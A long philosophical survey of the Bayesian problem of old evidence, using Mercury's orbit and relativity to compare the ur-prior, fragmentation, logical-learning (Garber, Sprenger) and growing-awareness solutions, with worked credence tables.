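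Jefferys, commenting on Mayo's post, went further and said that P(E) means nothing until someone states what it is conditional on. Mayo replied that if probability measures uncertainty, a known fact has none left. An objective Bayesian can agree that a person is no longer uncertain about a known fact, but still hold that the statement of that fact can have a probability below 1 relative to other statements. But someone still has to choose the conditioning information C, and so has to decide again what to do about Newcomb's report.

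### Starting from before all the evidence

Many Bayesians now describe support with an ur-prior, a hypothetical starting credence function that has not yet taken in any evidence. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, states the rule that goes with it. If up is a person's ur-prior and T is her total evidence, her credence in H should be

cr(H) = up(H|T).

Support is then defined by the comparison Skyrms suggested. E supports H if up(H|E and R) is greater than up(H|R), where R is the rest of what the physicist knows. She can stay certain of the anomaly because up doesn't depend on what she has learned. She also doesn't have to imagine a different history of the nineteenth century, but she must still decide what belongs in R.

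It is less clear what an ur-prior is. Meacham lists several candidates, including the credences a person started with and those she ought to have if she had no evidence. The first is a poor guide to relativity, since people start life with no opinion about it. The second works only if there is a correct answer to what someone with no evidence should believe. Rudolf Carnap hoped that principles of logical symmetry would single out one correct set of credences, but van Fraassen doubts that anyone will make that programme work.

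An ur-prior might also represent a person's standards for responding to evidence. Someone who sees a long run of black ravens and expects the next one to be black is using a standard she couldn't have learned from the ravens alone. The ur-prior would then describe something real about her, even though she never held it as a set of beliefs. But her standards may not give an exact probability for a theory she has just heard of. If she asks herself how plausible relativity seems apart from the evidence of Mercury's orbit, her answer may still reflect what she knows about that orbit.

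If any coherent standards are allowed, the amount of support also depends on whose standards are used. Howson makes this objection to James Hawthorne, who gives each person one function for what she believes and another for how strongly evidence supports theories. A follower of Karl Popper who gives every general scientific theory a starting probability of 0 could use Hawthorne's account and conclude that Mercury's orbit gives relativity no support.

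Ur-priors help with the static problem, since a physicist today can use hers to say that Mercury's orbit still supports relativity. They help less with the dynamic one. Suppose that a physicist's ur-prior and her other knowledge give the figures from the earlier example. Under the rule, her credence should be 0.83 once she has both the theory and the data. If it stayed at 0.2 until she saw Einstein's calculation, then by the rule 0.2 was a mistake, which she has now corrected. Meacham considers it an advantage of ur-priors that they allow such corrections, because ordinary conditionalization builds each new credence on the last one, even if the last one was wrong. But it doesn't seem that the physicist was unreasonable to have a credence of 0.2 before she saw the calculation.

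### One person with several sets of beliefs

Fleisher tries to make the missing credences part of the actual person. He draws on fragmentation, the idea that a person's mind holds several partial sets of beliefs and uses different ones for different tasks. The philosopher David Lewis gave himself as an example. He used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He never noticed the contradiction because he didn't use all three beliefs at once. Similarly, someone may fail to think of a country with three u's in its name, yet agree at once that Uruguay is one.

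Fleisher represents each fragment by a task, a credence function for that task, and the background knowledge available for it. When Einstein evaluated relativity, he opened a fragment whose background knowledge left out the anomaly. In that fragment, his credence in the anomaly was below 1, so the anomaly could support the theory. In the fragment he used for teaching astrophysics, he remained certain of the anomaly. A physicist today can open a new fragment whenever she reconsiders the theory, so Fleisher claims to solve both the static and the dynamic problem.

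This also lets him answer Howson's charge of incoherence, because each fragment can be coherent by itself. And he doesn't need a single correct way to delete E, because if there are several reasonable ways, a person may use any of them. But this makes support less definite. In the example with Newcomb's report, a rise of 0.08 and a rise of 0.63 could both be acceptable.

Without further limits, a person could justify almost any conclusion by choosing a convenient fragment. Fleisher suggests that all of a person's fragments should share one ur-prior, or at least have similar ones. He prefers the second requirement, which he states as a maximum distance between ur-priors. To show that it isn't trivial, he compares someone who takes a hundred black ravens as evidence that ravens are black with someone who takes them as evidence against it. He measures the distance between two ur-priors by adding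 up the differences between their credences in each possibility, and finds that an ur-prior of the first kind is about 0.25 away from the nearest one of the second kind.

That is a small distance. By the same measure, the two versions of the physicist in the eclipse example, who differ only in how surprising they found the bending of light, are 0.32 apart. A limit strict enough to exclude the perverse view of ravens would therefore also exclude this ordinary difference of opinion. Fleisher also concedes that, with many propositions, the limit might not exclude an ur-prior that is perverse only in rare cases. Those cases could include the theory under discussion.

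Fleisher argues that rival solutions already depend on something like fragmentation. Howson's original proposal gives one person two credence functions, one that includes the evidence E and one that doesn't. So do Hawthorne's proposal and, as Fleisher reads it, Eells's distinction between confirmation and being evidence. Daniel Garber, who held that scientists learn that the theory implies the evidence, applied Bayesian rules to one problem at a time rather than to everything a person believes. Fleisher concludes that these authors could drop their other commitments and keep the fragmentation.

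The similarity is real, but it may count against Fleisher as much as for him. Lewis had failed to put his beliefs together, whereas Einstein knew he was leaving the anomaly out. Fleisher says people can create fragments on purpose to judge a theory fairly. Such a fragment looks a lot like a supposition, and Howson could say he was describing the same thing.

Solving the dynamic problem also takes more than finding a credence function without E. Einstein's fragment gives the anomaly a probability of 1 if relativity is true, so it already includes the result of his November 1915 calculation. Pregel (2023), in *Reply to Sprenger's "A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence"*, raises a related difficulty for Sprenger, who combines Howson's deletion with Garber's approach. For Pregel, the dynamic problem is to explain the effect of an insight. Einstein's insight was that his theory gave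 the right figure, and he already knew about Mercury when he had it.

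## Counting the discovery that the theory explains the evidence

Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), proposes to treat Einstein's insight of November 1915 as the new evidence. Let X be the claim that H entails E, or in this case that relativity entails the anomaly. Einstein's credence in relativity then rose by ordinary conditionalization, on X instead of E:

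new P(H) = old P(H|X).

Ilkka Niiniluoto made a similar proposal in the same year. Glymour's *Theory and Evidence* already contained an early version, because Garber had suggested it to him while the book was in manuscript.

The obstacle is that coherence requires credence 1 in every logical truth, and X, if true, is a logical truth. Garber thinks this requirement creates the dynamic problem. A logically omniscient physicist would see at once which known facts a new theory entails, so her first credence in the theory would take them all into account, and it would be correct that no old fact could raise it later. But real physicists are not logically omniscient, and Garber finds it absurd to call someone irrational for not knowing the first prime above a million when nobody is irrational for not knowing how many books the Library of Congress holds.

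### A sentence the physicist can be unsure of

Logic textbooks usually translate "if H then E" as the material conditional, which means "not-H or E". Einstein can't have learned this, because the material conditional is true whenever E is true. Anyone certain of Mercury's anomaly is already certain that "either relativity is false or the anomaly is real". They are just as certain that "either Darwin was wrong or the anomaly is real", although Darwin's theory has no bearing on Mercury's orbit.

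I. J. Good's rule for logical learning fails for a similar reason. A person who learns that H entails E sets P(E|H) to 1 and then adjusts her other credences until they are coherent. If she is already certain of E, P(E|H) is already 1, so she changes nothing. Even when E is new, the rule doesn't determine her new credences. Someone with P(H) = 0.2 and P(H and E) = 0.1 could lower P(H) to 0.1, raise P(H and E) to 0.2, or move both to 0.3.

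Garber instead adds X to the physicist's language as an atomic sentence, which her credence function treats as a unit with no internal structure. He compares Bayesian theory to a hand-held calculator for particular problems, not a robot that has to represent all of science. The physicist enters only the sentences she is concerned with, here H, E and X. Her possibilities are the eight ways of making those three sentences true or false. Coherence requires certainty only about what is true in all eight, such as "X or not X". Since X is false in four of them, she can give it any credence. The meaning of X matters outside the calculator, when she checks a proof and decides whether X is true.

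One rule connects X to the other sentences. It is a version of modus ponens, the inference from "H" and "H entails E" to "E":

P(H and E and X) = P(H and X).

This gives credence 0 to the possibility in which H and X are true and E is false. Garber proves that the rule doesn't bring back logical omniscience, because at least one coherent credence function obeys it and still gives every such entailment sentence a credence strictly between 0 and 1, except those in which a tautology entails a contradiction.

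Take a physicist who is certain of the anomaly and has a credence of 0.2 in relativity. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that relativity entails the anomaly if relativity is true, and a 20% chance if it is false. Her credences are then:

| | X true | X false |
|---|---|---|
| Relativity true | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Relativity false | 0.16 | 0.64 |

When she learns X, she rules out the right-hand column, and her credence in relativity becomes 0.12 / 0.28, or about 0.43. Her credence in the anomaly stays at 1. If she had learned that relativity doesn't entail the anomaly, her credence in relativity would have fallen to 0.08 / 0.72, or about 0.11.

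How much her credence in relativity rises depends on how much X would have surprised her if relativity were false. In the earlier example, learning of the anomaly itself raised a physicist's credence in relativity from 0.2 to 0.83. For learning X to have the same effect, this physicist would have to think X twenty times as likely if relativity is true as if it is false. Her credences in X might be 0.6 if relativity is true and 0.03 if it is false, for example.

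### A rise that the rules allow

Garber also proves that for any credences in H and X strictly between 0 and 1, infinitely many coherent credence functions obey modus ponens, are certain of E, and make P(H|X) greater than P(H). But his method of proof gives other results just as easily. In the example, P(H) is 0.2 and P(X) is 0.28. Keeping those two fixed, one can still vary how much credence goes to their both being true:

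| Credence in "H and X" | Credence in H after learning X |
|---|---|
| 0.028 | 0.10 |
| 0.056 | 0.20 |
| 0.12 | 0.43 |
| 0.20 | 0.71 |

The theorem shows only that confidence in a theory can rise. Every row is coherent and obeys modus ponens, so a physicist who became less confident in relativity after Einstein's calculation would have broken none of the rules.

X raises the credence in H exactly when P(X|H) is greater than P(X|not H). Garber says he could not find an illuminating description of when a person ought to meet this condition. She needn't meet it, for example, if H is a hypothesis in biology and E is Kepler's laws. He leaves it to historians to check, case by case, whether scientists were unsure of X, whether their credences met the condition, and whether learning X changed their minds. According to Garber, Glymour suggested in discussion that Einstein's case fits.

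The condition can hold because the known fact E connects X to the truth of relativity. This may seem odd, since X is a piece of mathematics, and what Einstein's equations imply about Mercury doesn't depend on whether gravity obeys them. But a true theory can't entail anything false, so if relativity is true and has a definite consequence for Mercury's orbit, that consequence has to be the observed one, whereas a false theory could entail any number of wrong figures. Later authors have tried to turn roughly this argument into a proof.

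### Jeffrey and Earman

Richard Jeffrey published the first such attempt in the same volume as Garber's paper. He added the sentence Y, "H entails not-E", and assumed the following:

- The person is certain of E.
- Her credences in H, X and Y are all strictly between 0 and 1.
- She gives credence 0 to "X and Y", since a consistent theory can't entail both E and its negation.
- Modus ponens holds for Y, so P(H and not-E and Y) = P(H and Y).
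- P(H|X or Y) is at least as great as P(H).

The proof is short. She is certain of E, so Y would refute H, and P(H and Y) is 0. All of H's credence within "X or Y" therefore lies in X:

P(H|X or Y) = P(H and X) / [P(X) + P(Y)].

Dividing by P(X) alone gives a larger number, P(H|X). So P(H|X) is greater than P(H|X or Y), which by the last assumption is at least P(H).

That last assumption is the weak one. It says that learning that a theory makes some definite prediction about E, without learning which, should not lower one's credence in the theory. Jeffrey's example was Newton, who was convinced that his theory of gravitation would have consequences for the tides before he knew whether they were the right ones. In *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, Sprenger objects that making definite predictions is a good reason to work on a theory but a poor reason to believe it, since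 a theory that makes more of them has more ways of being wrong.

The physicist example supports him. If her credence in Y is 0.3, P(H|X or Y) is 0.12 / 0.58, or 0.207, and Jeffrey's assumption just holds. If her credence in Y is 0.4, P(H|X or Y) drops to 0.176 and the assumption fails, though learning X would still raise her credence in H to 0.43. So the assumption excludes people whose confidence would rise in just the way Jeffrey wanted to explain. Earman also noticed that if X and Y seem equally likely, P(H|X) has to be at least twice P(H), so the assumption can't then hold for any theory that starts with a probability above 0.5.

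Earman suggested two replacements in 1992. One is that H is more credible given X than given that H entails neither E nor its negation. This does guarantee that learning X raises the credence in H, because P(H) is a weighted average of the credences in H given X, given Y (where it is 0) and given neither. If the credence given X is greater than the credence given neither, it is also greater than the average. But, as Sprenger says, the condition comes very close to assuming what it was supposed to prove.

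Earman proposed instead that the person is certain from the start that H entails either E or its negation. P(H|X or Y) then equals P(H), and Jeffrey's proof works. But scientists rarely have this certainty about a new theory, and Earman himself cited the gap in the 1915 derivation as evidence that Einstein lacked it.

### Bringing in the rival theories

Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson changed what the person learns. In their 2015 version, X is the proposition that H adequately explains E, which doesn't require H to entail E, and Y is the proposition that H's best competitor adequately explains E. They compare the credence in H across four cases. H should be more credible when it alone explains E than when neither theory does or when only the competitor does. When both explain E, H should be more credible than when only the competitor does, and at least as credible as when neither does.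 These conditions guarantee that learning X raises the credence in H.

They need no exact numbers and sound sensible, and M. Kao has defended them with case studies from the history of quantum theory. But Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, find a gap. The four conditions don't guarantee that H gains when a person learns that H explains the evidence and its competitor doesn't. These invented credences satisfy all four:

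| Relativity explains the anomaly | Best rival explains it | Credence in this case | Credence in relativity given this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| No | No | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| No | Yes | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The overall credence in relativity is 0.55. Learning only that relativity explains the anomaly raises it to about 0.82, as the theorem implies. Also learning that the rival fails lowers it to 0.4, below its starting value. This happens because relativity is most credible in the second row, where its rival does equally well, and none of the four conditions rules this out.

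Eva and Hartmann can close the gap by requiring H to be exactly as credible when both theories explain E as when neither does. Learning that H explains E, that its rival does not, or both then raises the credence in H. But they point out that this requirement is too strong for some cases. If every serious rival already explains E, learning that H does too may give H no support, yet under the strengthened conditions it still raises the credence in H.

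They therefore replace X and Y with one sentence, A: "H is the only available hypothesis that adequately accounts for E". On their reading of the history, relativity gained so much because Mercury's orbit was a mystery. Le Verrier had suggested an unseen planet, Vulcan, and Hugo von Seeliger a ring of matter around the Sun, but neither idea was a serious competitor by 1915. Their model assumes only that P(H|A) is greater than P(H|not A). A person who becomes more confident of A, without necessarily becoming certain, then updates by a rule of Jeffrey's:

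new P(H) = P(H|A) × new P(A) + P(H|not A) × new P(not A).

Suppose a physicist's credence in relativity is 0.6 given A and 0.1 given not A. If her credence in A is 0.2, her credence in relativity is also 0.2. If Einstein's calculation then raises her credence in A to 0.9, her credence in relativity rises to 0.55.

The model is simple and avoids most of the assumptions that caused trouble for its predecessors. But Eva and Hartmann note that their one assumption is equivalent to P(H|A) being greater than P(H). They had agreed with Sprenger that Earman's condition begs the question, and it is hard to see why theirs doesn't. Their assumption is more plausible than Earman's, but because it restates the conclusion, it doesn't explain why the conclusion holds.

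Jeffrey's rule also requires P(H|not A) to stay at 0.1 while the credence in A changes. Before the calculation, "not A" mostly covered cases where relativity failed to explain the anomaly. Afterwards, it covers only cases where both relativity and something else explain it. Relativity seems more credible in these cases, so P(H|not A) should have risen.

### Sprenger's combination

Sprenger gets further with the question of why X should favour H at all. He borrows Howson's idea of a credence function that doesn't take E for granted. His function, p, stands for a scientist who understands the theory and how theories bear on data, but who reasons imperfectly and doesn't know the whole record of observations. He assumes three things about p:

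- If H is true and entails E, then E is certain: p(E|H and X) = 1.
- If H is false, whether H entails E makes no difference to the credence in E, which is above 0 either way.
- If H is true and does not entail E, the credence in E is below a certain limit. The limit is the odds of X given H divided by the odds of X given not H.

He illustrates the assumption about a false H with the example of Steven, whose employer has refused him leave for a ski trip. Steven says that if he were going, he would buy a new winter jacket. Since he isn't going, his remark gives us no reason to think he is more or less likely to buy one.

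From these assumptions it follows that p(H|E and X) is greater than p(H|E). Suppose the scientist starts with a credence of 0.2 in relativity and thinks there is a 10% chance that it entails the anomaly, whether or not it is true. She gives the anomaly a credence of 0.05 unless relativity is true and entails it. Her credence in relativity then depends on what she learns:

| What she learns | Credence in relativity |
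|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 |
| Only that relativity entails the anomaly (X) | 0.20 |
| Only that the anomaly is real (E) | 0.42 |
| Both | 0.83 |

The derivation alone gives her no evidence for or against relativity. But once she knows about the anomaly, she thinks X is about 69% likely if relativity is true and still only 10% likely if it is false. This is because, if relativity is true, the most likely reason for such a surprising orbit is that relativity requires it. So she now meets the condition that Garber couldn't explain, without anyone having assumed it.

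The limit is the weakest of the three assumptions. In the example the odds of X are the same whether or not H is true, so the limit is 1 and causes no difficulty. But a scientist who thinks E unlikely might doubt that a true theory would entail it. If she thinks X 10% likely given H and 20% likely given not H, the limit falls to about 0.44. Sprenger argues that this will usually be high enough, because E shouldn't be taken for granted when H doesn't fully account for it. Eva and Hartmann reply that a person can have unrelated reasons to expect E. Someone sitting at a desk can be very confident that it is sunny outside while knowing that sitting there has nothing to do with the weather. So the limit is not a general law of rational belief. This objection is weaker in the case of Mercury, because nothing else in physics led anyone to expect the anomaly.

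The more serious worry is about the function p. Eva and Hartmann doubt that understanding the theory and data well is enough to settle what p should be. Cosmologists understand both well and still disagree about how strongly the observations support dark matter. Xu doubts Howson's assumption that Einstein could have assigned a probability to Mercury's orbit while pretending not to know it, and the same doubt applies to p.

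Pregel thinks that this proof solves the wrong problem, because Einstein already knew about the anomaly when he had his insight. One reply is that conditioning on E puts the evidence back. In the table, the scientist with a credence of 0.42 is certain of the anomaly, and learning X raises her credence to 0.83. If Einstein's credences in October 1915 looked like hers, the proof describes his insight too. Pregel rejects this reply, but his argument works only for someone whose credence wouldn't have changed on learning X anyway, such as a logically omniscient reasoner. His better point is that p alone may account for the support. If Bayesian support always concerns credences that leave E out, we can already use Howson's method to say that Mercury's orbit supports relativity, and there is no dynamic problem left for X to solve.

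In a 2019 book, Sprenger and Hartmann address what they call a "hybrid" problem, which is whether the discovery of X ought to support H for the scientific community, regardless of what the discoverer was thinking. Pregel accepts that this is worth knowing, since scientists work out implications over time, but he doesn't think it answers the original question.

Sprenger also gives a version for theories that make E very likely without entailing it, in which p(E|H and X) is slightly below 1. In *Inductive explanation and Garber–Style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, Kinney (2019) examines this extension and Hartmann and Fitelson's, and argues that such solutions are either unsound or under-motivated.

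### Theories built to fit, and discoveries that grow old

None of these proposals helps when the theorist designed H to account for E, because she knew X from the start and has no discovery to make. Garber, like Eells, thinks this is the right result, since the theorist's initial credence in H already reflects its fit with E. Sprenger agrees, and sees it as an advantage of his model that it distinguishes such theories from ones that explain the evidence unexpectedly.

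But E can still seem to support a theory built to fit it, as the rash supported the doctor's diagnosis. Similarly, a student who hears in a single lecture what relativity says and that it explains Mercury's orbit is never unsure of X, but she would still give the orbit as one of her reasons for believing the theory. A defender can say that the orbit was already counted in her first credence. That may be so, but working out how much it contributed means comparing her credence with one that leaves the orbit out, and X was supposed to make that calculation unnecessary.

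The static problem remains for everyone else as well. Physicists today are as certain that relativity entails the anomaly as they are of the anomaly itself. P(X) is now 1, so P(H|X) equals P(H), and the discovery has itself become old evidence. Garber set the static problem aside, assuming that some form of Howson's approach would solve it. His proposal therefore covers the moment of discovery and depends on Howson's approach afterward.

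### How much logic X contains

Van Fraassen asks what makes X mean "H entails E". The only rule governing X is modus ponens, which many other sentences also obey. One is "H and E", and anyone who learned that would become certain of H. Van Fraassen imagines a stubborn, old-fashioned Bayesian who insists that scientists must have conditionalized on something in 1915 and calls it X, without knowing what it was. This Bayesian could also prove Garber's theorems, but nobody would say he had explained anything.

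Van Fraassen therefore asks for a second rule, based on conditional proof, in which one shows that H entails E by assuming H and deriving E. The rule says that a person should be certain of X if H never comes without E in any state of belief from some suitable range. The obvious range is the states she could reach by learning more. But a physicist who is already certain of the anomaly remains certain of it in all of these states, so H never comes without E, and she has to be certain of X before doing any calculation. Van Fraassen proves that under this rule X always has the same credence as the material conditional, which brings back Glymour's problem. To avoid this, the range would have to include states in which she is unsure of E, and he thinks it is hopeless to try to specify them.

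A defender of X doesn't have to accept the rule in this form. Physicists concluded that relativity entails the anomaly from a derivation that starts with Einstein's equations, and their certainty about the anomaly played no part in it. Garber rejects a similar rule, under which anyone certain of "not-H or E" must be certain of X. His reason is that a person may be certain of "not-H or E" just because she thinks H is false. This is a fair answer, but it relies on a difference between a derivation and a mere certainty that the credences don't represent. Models that spread credence over logically impossible states are meant to supply some of the missing structure.

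Eells found a related oddity, which Howson calls "selective blindness". Coherence still requires the physicist to be certain of every tautology in her language. So she may have to be certain of "if U then V" because of its form, yet remain unsure whether H entails E, even though H and E have the same form as U and V. Garber could remove this oddity by requiring certainty about entailments that follow from words like "and" and "not". He thinks little would be lost, because the entailments that matter in science usually need stronger logic or mathematics. Howson replies that the same mismatch can arise in stronger logics.

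Glymour accepted that what matters is discovering a relation between theory and evidence, but he thought that credences add little. He was more interested in what that relation is. On his account, which he called bootstrapping, evidence supports a hypothesis when the data, combined with some background theory, yield an instance of the hypothesis but could have failed to. Garber shows that this relation is too easy to find. Given an equation from physics and some figures from a sociological survey, one can always invent a background theory that turns the figures into an instance of the equation. Something has to explain why nobody would take this seriously, and Garber suggests that it is a low credence in the hypothesis given that such a relation holds.

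### Whether the orbit or the derivation did the confirming

Howson intends his objection to rule out the whole approach. Physicists have said since 1915 that Mercury's motion confirmed relativity, and most consider it the strongest of the theory's three early tests, ahead of the bending of starlight and gravitational redshift. Einstein himself wrote that he had found an important confirmation in the turning of Mercury's orbit. Garber has to say that they all misidentified the evidence, since on his account their confidence rose because they discovered that relativity entails the motion, not because of the motion itself.

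Howson thinks this conclusion doesn't follow. The discovery of X almost certainly caused physicists to become more confident, but a cause of confidence needn't be a reason for it. A drug could also make someone believe in relativity, but it wouldn't be evidence for the theory. He also finds it bizarre that a statement like X should confirm a theory about gravity. Logicians can translate any statement of this kind into one about whole numbers, so a truth of arithmetic would support a claim about the physical world.

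But arithmetic often does this when someone already knows the relevant facts. A detective may know when the murder took place, how far the station is from the house and when the last train left. When she calculates that the suspect had time to catch the train, she has good reason to be more suspicious. The drug comparison doesn't fit her case.

The table for Sprenger's model suggests that Howson and Garber each describe half of what happened. Learning the derivation without knowing about the anomaly leaves the credence at 0.2, so the derivation can't be all of the evidence. The anomaly without the derivation raises it to 0.42, and only the two together raise it to 0.83. Someone who learns about the orbit last will naturally say that the orbit confirmed the theory. Physicists in 1915 learned the derivation last but still said that the orbit confirmed the theory, perhaps because "Mercury's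 orbit confirms relativity" is a short way of saying that relativity accounts for a fact that was otherwise very surprising.

Howson also argues that these solutions are incoherent once we analyze the structure of the sentences they treat as atomic. If X is true, it is equivalent to a logical truth and must have credence 1. He says the same applies to Hartmann and Fitelson's version, because if relativity meets our background standards for a good explanation, those standards will entail that it does. He is right that nobody can keep the axioms for the full language of science and also be unsure of X. Garber deliberately gives up those axioms. Howson prefers to keep them, comparing them to deductive logic, which nobody wants to weaken just because no procedure can identify every logical truth.

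Howson's own calculation, which treats probability as a relation between statements, sets the probability of the anomaly given relativity at 1. That number was always correct, but nobody could use it until Einstein had done the derivation. A physicist in December 1915 can use the calculation to work out how confident to be. But it can't represent the same physicist in October, who hadn't seen the derivation and had a reasonable credence of 0.2. Howson concedes that Garber drew attention to a problem every Bayesian must eventually face, since mathematicians also speak of evidence for unproved conjectures such as the Riemann hypothesis.

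## Theories that nobody had yet thought of

Howson and Garber both start with a physicist who already has some credence in relativity. But for most of the time that astronomers knew about Mercury's anomaly, nobody had thought of the theory. In the standard Bayesian model, a reasoner lists every hypothesis at the start and divides a total credence of 1 among them. A theory missing from the list in effect has credence 0, and conditionalization can never raise it. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, therefore think that new theories are a bigger problem for Bayesians than most accounts of old evidence suggest. A reasoner has to add relativity to the list before asking whether Mercury's orbit supports it.

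### Leaving room on the list

In 1970 Abner Shimony suggested adding to the list a catch-all hypothesis that none of the theories formulated so far is true. When someone invents a new theory, the reasoner takes that theory's credence from the catch-all. John Earman called this "shaving off".

Suppose a physicist takes two explanations of Mercury's orbit seriously, Le Verrier's unseen planet and Seeliger's ring of matter, and reserves 0.4 for the catch-all. She then hears of relativity and gives it 0.3. (The numbers are invented.)

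| Hypothesis | Credence before | Credence after | Share among named theories before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen planet | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Ring of matter | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Relativity | | 0.3 | | 0.33 |
| None of these | 0.4 | 0.1 | | |

Her credences in the planet and the ring don't change, because relativity's credence comes entirely from the catch-all. But scientists usually compare the theories they have, and the planet and the ring now each have a smaller share of the credence given to those theories. Both shares shrink by the same proportion, so the planet is still twice as credible as the ring.

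Earman objected that the physicist has only 0.1 left for all the theories anyone will ever propose after relativity, so later theories start with smaller and smaller credences. She also needs P(E) to update on a new observation E, and P(E) depends partly on how likely E is if none of her theories is true. That likelihood is unclear because the catch-all makes no definite prediction.

Wenmackers and Romeijn respond by leaving both numbers unspecified. Without them the physicist can't calculate how credible any theory is outright, but she can still compare two named theories, because P(E) cancels:

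P(H₁|E) / P(H₂|E) = [P(E|H₁) × P(H₁)] / [P(E|H₂) × P(H₂)].

If she wants definite credences, she has to suppose that one of the named theories is true. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this limitation. It seems a fair description of how scientists compare models, but it means she can't use their framework to work out how much to believe relativity without that supposition.

### The food inspector

Their main example is a food inspector who suspects that a restaurant is ignoring hygiene rules. Each dish has a 1% chance of containing salmonella if the kitchen is clean and a 20% chance if it is careless. She orders five dishes, and all five test strips come out positive. The probability of this is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, for a clean kitchen and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, for a careless one. If she began with equal credences, she is now almost certain that the kitchen is careless. But even a careless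 kitchen would rarely produce this result, and it occurs to her that the strips may be contaminated, in which case they would always come out positive.

She now goes back and gives the new hypothesis the starting credence it would have had if she had thought of it earlier. With a third for each hypothesis, her credences after the five tests are:

| Hypothesis | Probability of five positives | Credence with two hypotheses | Credence with three |
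|---|---|---|---|
| Clean kitchen | 0.0000000001 | 0.0000003 | 0.0000000001 |
| Careless kitchen | 0.00032 | 0.9999997 | 0.0003 |
| Contaminated strips | 1 | | 0.9997 |

The new hypothesis is now 3,125 times as credible as the careless kitchen, so the old evidence strongly supports it. A careless kitchen is still about three million times as credible as a clean one. She had recorded the evidence as five infected dishes, but the new hypothesis means she can now claim only five positive strips.

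Wenmackers and Romeijn call this method of working backwards "vocal". In their "silent" alternative, the inspector directly chooses a present credence for the new hypothesis and scales down the others. This is simpler, but it isn't clear that the five tests influenced her choice. They recommend the silent method for ordinary work and the vocal one when a new theory arrives.

The vocal method allows evidence already in hand to support a new theory, but the resulting confidence depends on the starting credence. If the inspector thinks that only one batch of strips in a thousand is contaminated, her credence in contamination ends up at 0.86, not 0.9997. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest using known frequencies to set starting credences, and the inspector could probably find out how often strips are faulty. Theories like relativity have no similar record, so a physicist has to ask how credible relativity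 would have been without the evidence of Mercury's orbit, the question that Howson and the defenders of ur-priors had trouble answering.

### Reverse Bayesianism

Economists arrived at the same rule by studying people who discover possibilities they had never considered. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, infer a person's credences from her choices, and assume that a discovery does not change how she would choose among her old options if she set the new possibility aside. It follows that for any two of the old possibilities A and B,

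new P(A) / new P(B) = old P(A) / old P(B).

Reverse Bayesianism gets its name because conditionalization scales the surviving credences up by a common factor, while a discovery scales the old ones down. Karni and Vierø (2016) later also model people who expect to discover something they can't yet imagine, which is close to having a catch-all.

Reverse Bayesianism determines how the old credences shrink, but not how much credence the new theory receives. The inspector could give the theory that the strips are contaminated a credence of 0.9997 because of the five tests, or ignore the tests and give it a third. Both choices preserve the ratio between the credences for a careless kitchen and a clean one. The rule therefore permits counting old evidence in favor of a new theory, but doesn't require it.

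Philosophers have also questioned whether the ratios should always stay the same. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that the rule is compelling only under the assumptions its advocates introduce, and that it isn't a general requirement of rationality. They say that when awareness grows, it becomes harder to distinguish a person's old commitments from their new ones.

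Suppose a detective thinks that either the butler or the only house guest committed a murder, and gives each a credence of 1/2. Then she realises that there may have been a second guest, equally suspicious. It seems reasonable to give each of the three people 1/3, but this makes "a guest did it" twice as credible as "the butler did it", when the two used to be equally credible. A defender of the rule can say that her old claim was about the first guest in particular, and that this guest is still as credible a suspect as the butler. But her old credences don't show which of the two claims she had in mind, because she had never needed to distinguish them.

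Old evidence raises the same difficulty. Suppose the physicist considers only named theories and is certain of Mercury's anomaly. When relativity appears, her credence in the unseen planet drops from 0.67 to 0.44, but her credence in the anomaly stays at 1, so the ratio between them changes. If the rule required her to keep this ratio fixed, she would have to give relativity no credence or start doubting the anomaly. A defender of the rule can restrict it to the possibilities she had before, and compare the planet only with "the anomaly is real and either the planet or the ring causes it". This works, but it requires deciding how her old claims fit the new list.

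In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) thinks that Anna Mahtani's 2021 counterexamples show the need for such a step. On his account, a person first revises what she is aware of and then extends her beliefs to cover it. He argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second. A discovery can also discredit an old possibility altogether, and Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalize the original model to allow for this.

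### Dr. Bad

Counting old evidence in favor of new theories also makes it possible to cheat. In *Problem of Old Evidence*, a page on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, Demski imagines a rival of Einstein called Dr. Bad, whose "theory of gravity" is a list of every observation astronomers have made of the orbits of celestial bodies. The list fits those observations at least as well as relativity does. Intuitively, it explains nothing, but Bayes' theorem takes into account only a theory's starting credence and its fit with the evidence, not whether it explains anything.

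Scientists often guard against this by giving special weight to predictions made in advance. Dr. Bad's list of past orbits, for example, contains no figure for the bending of starlight. But if only advance predictions count, Mercury's orbit no longer supports relativity. Demski thinks such a policy is crude and could slow the search for truth.

An ordinary Bayesian whose finite list of hypotheses includes the true one will, with probability 1, end up making the right predictions. In *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) prove that Wenmackers and Romeijn's reasoner has no such guarantee, because new theories that fit the past too closely, like Dr. Bad's, can keep arriving.

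Suppose an observer has watched twenty tosses of a fair coin, and the theories she is considering include the fair-coin theory. A newcomer proposes a theory that gives probability 1 to exactly those twenty results and a 90% chance of heads on the next toss. The observer gives this theory a starting credence of 1/1,000. The fair-coin theory gave the twenty results a probability of about one in a million, so her credence in the new theory rises to about 0.999, and her credence in heads on the next toss is about 0.9. Later tosses will count against the new theory, but by then someone else may have proposed another theory fitted to all the results so far.

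Giving each new theory half the starting credence of the one before doesn't solve the problem. If the theories already on her list treat every toss as 50/50, waiting one more toss before adding the next theory makes up for the halving. Her predictions may then never settle at 1/2, even though the true theory was on her list all along. This failure requires an endless supply of bad theories. If the supply is limited, the guarantee holds. Sterkenburg and de Heide also accept that sensible scientists look for new theories mainly when the ones they have fit badly.

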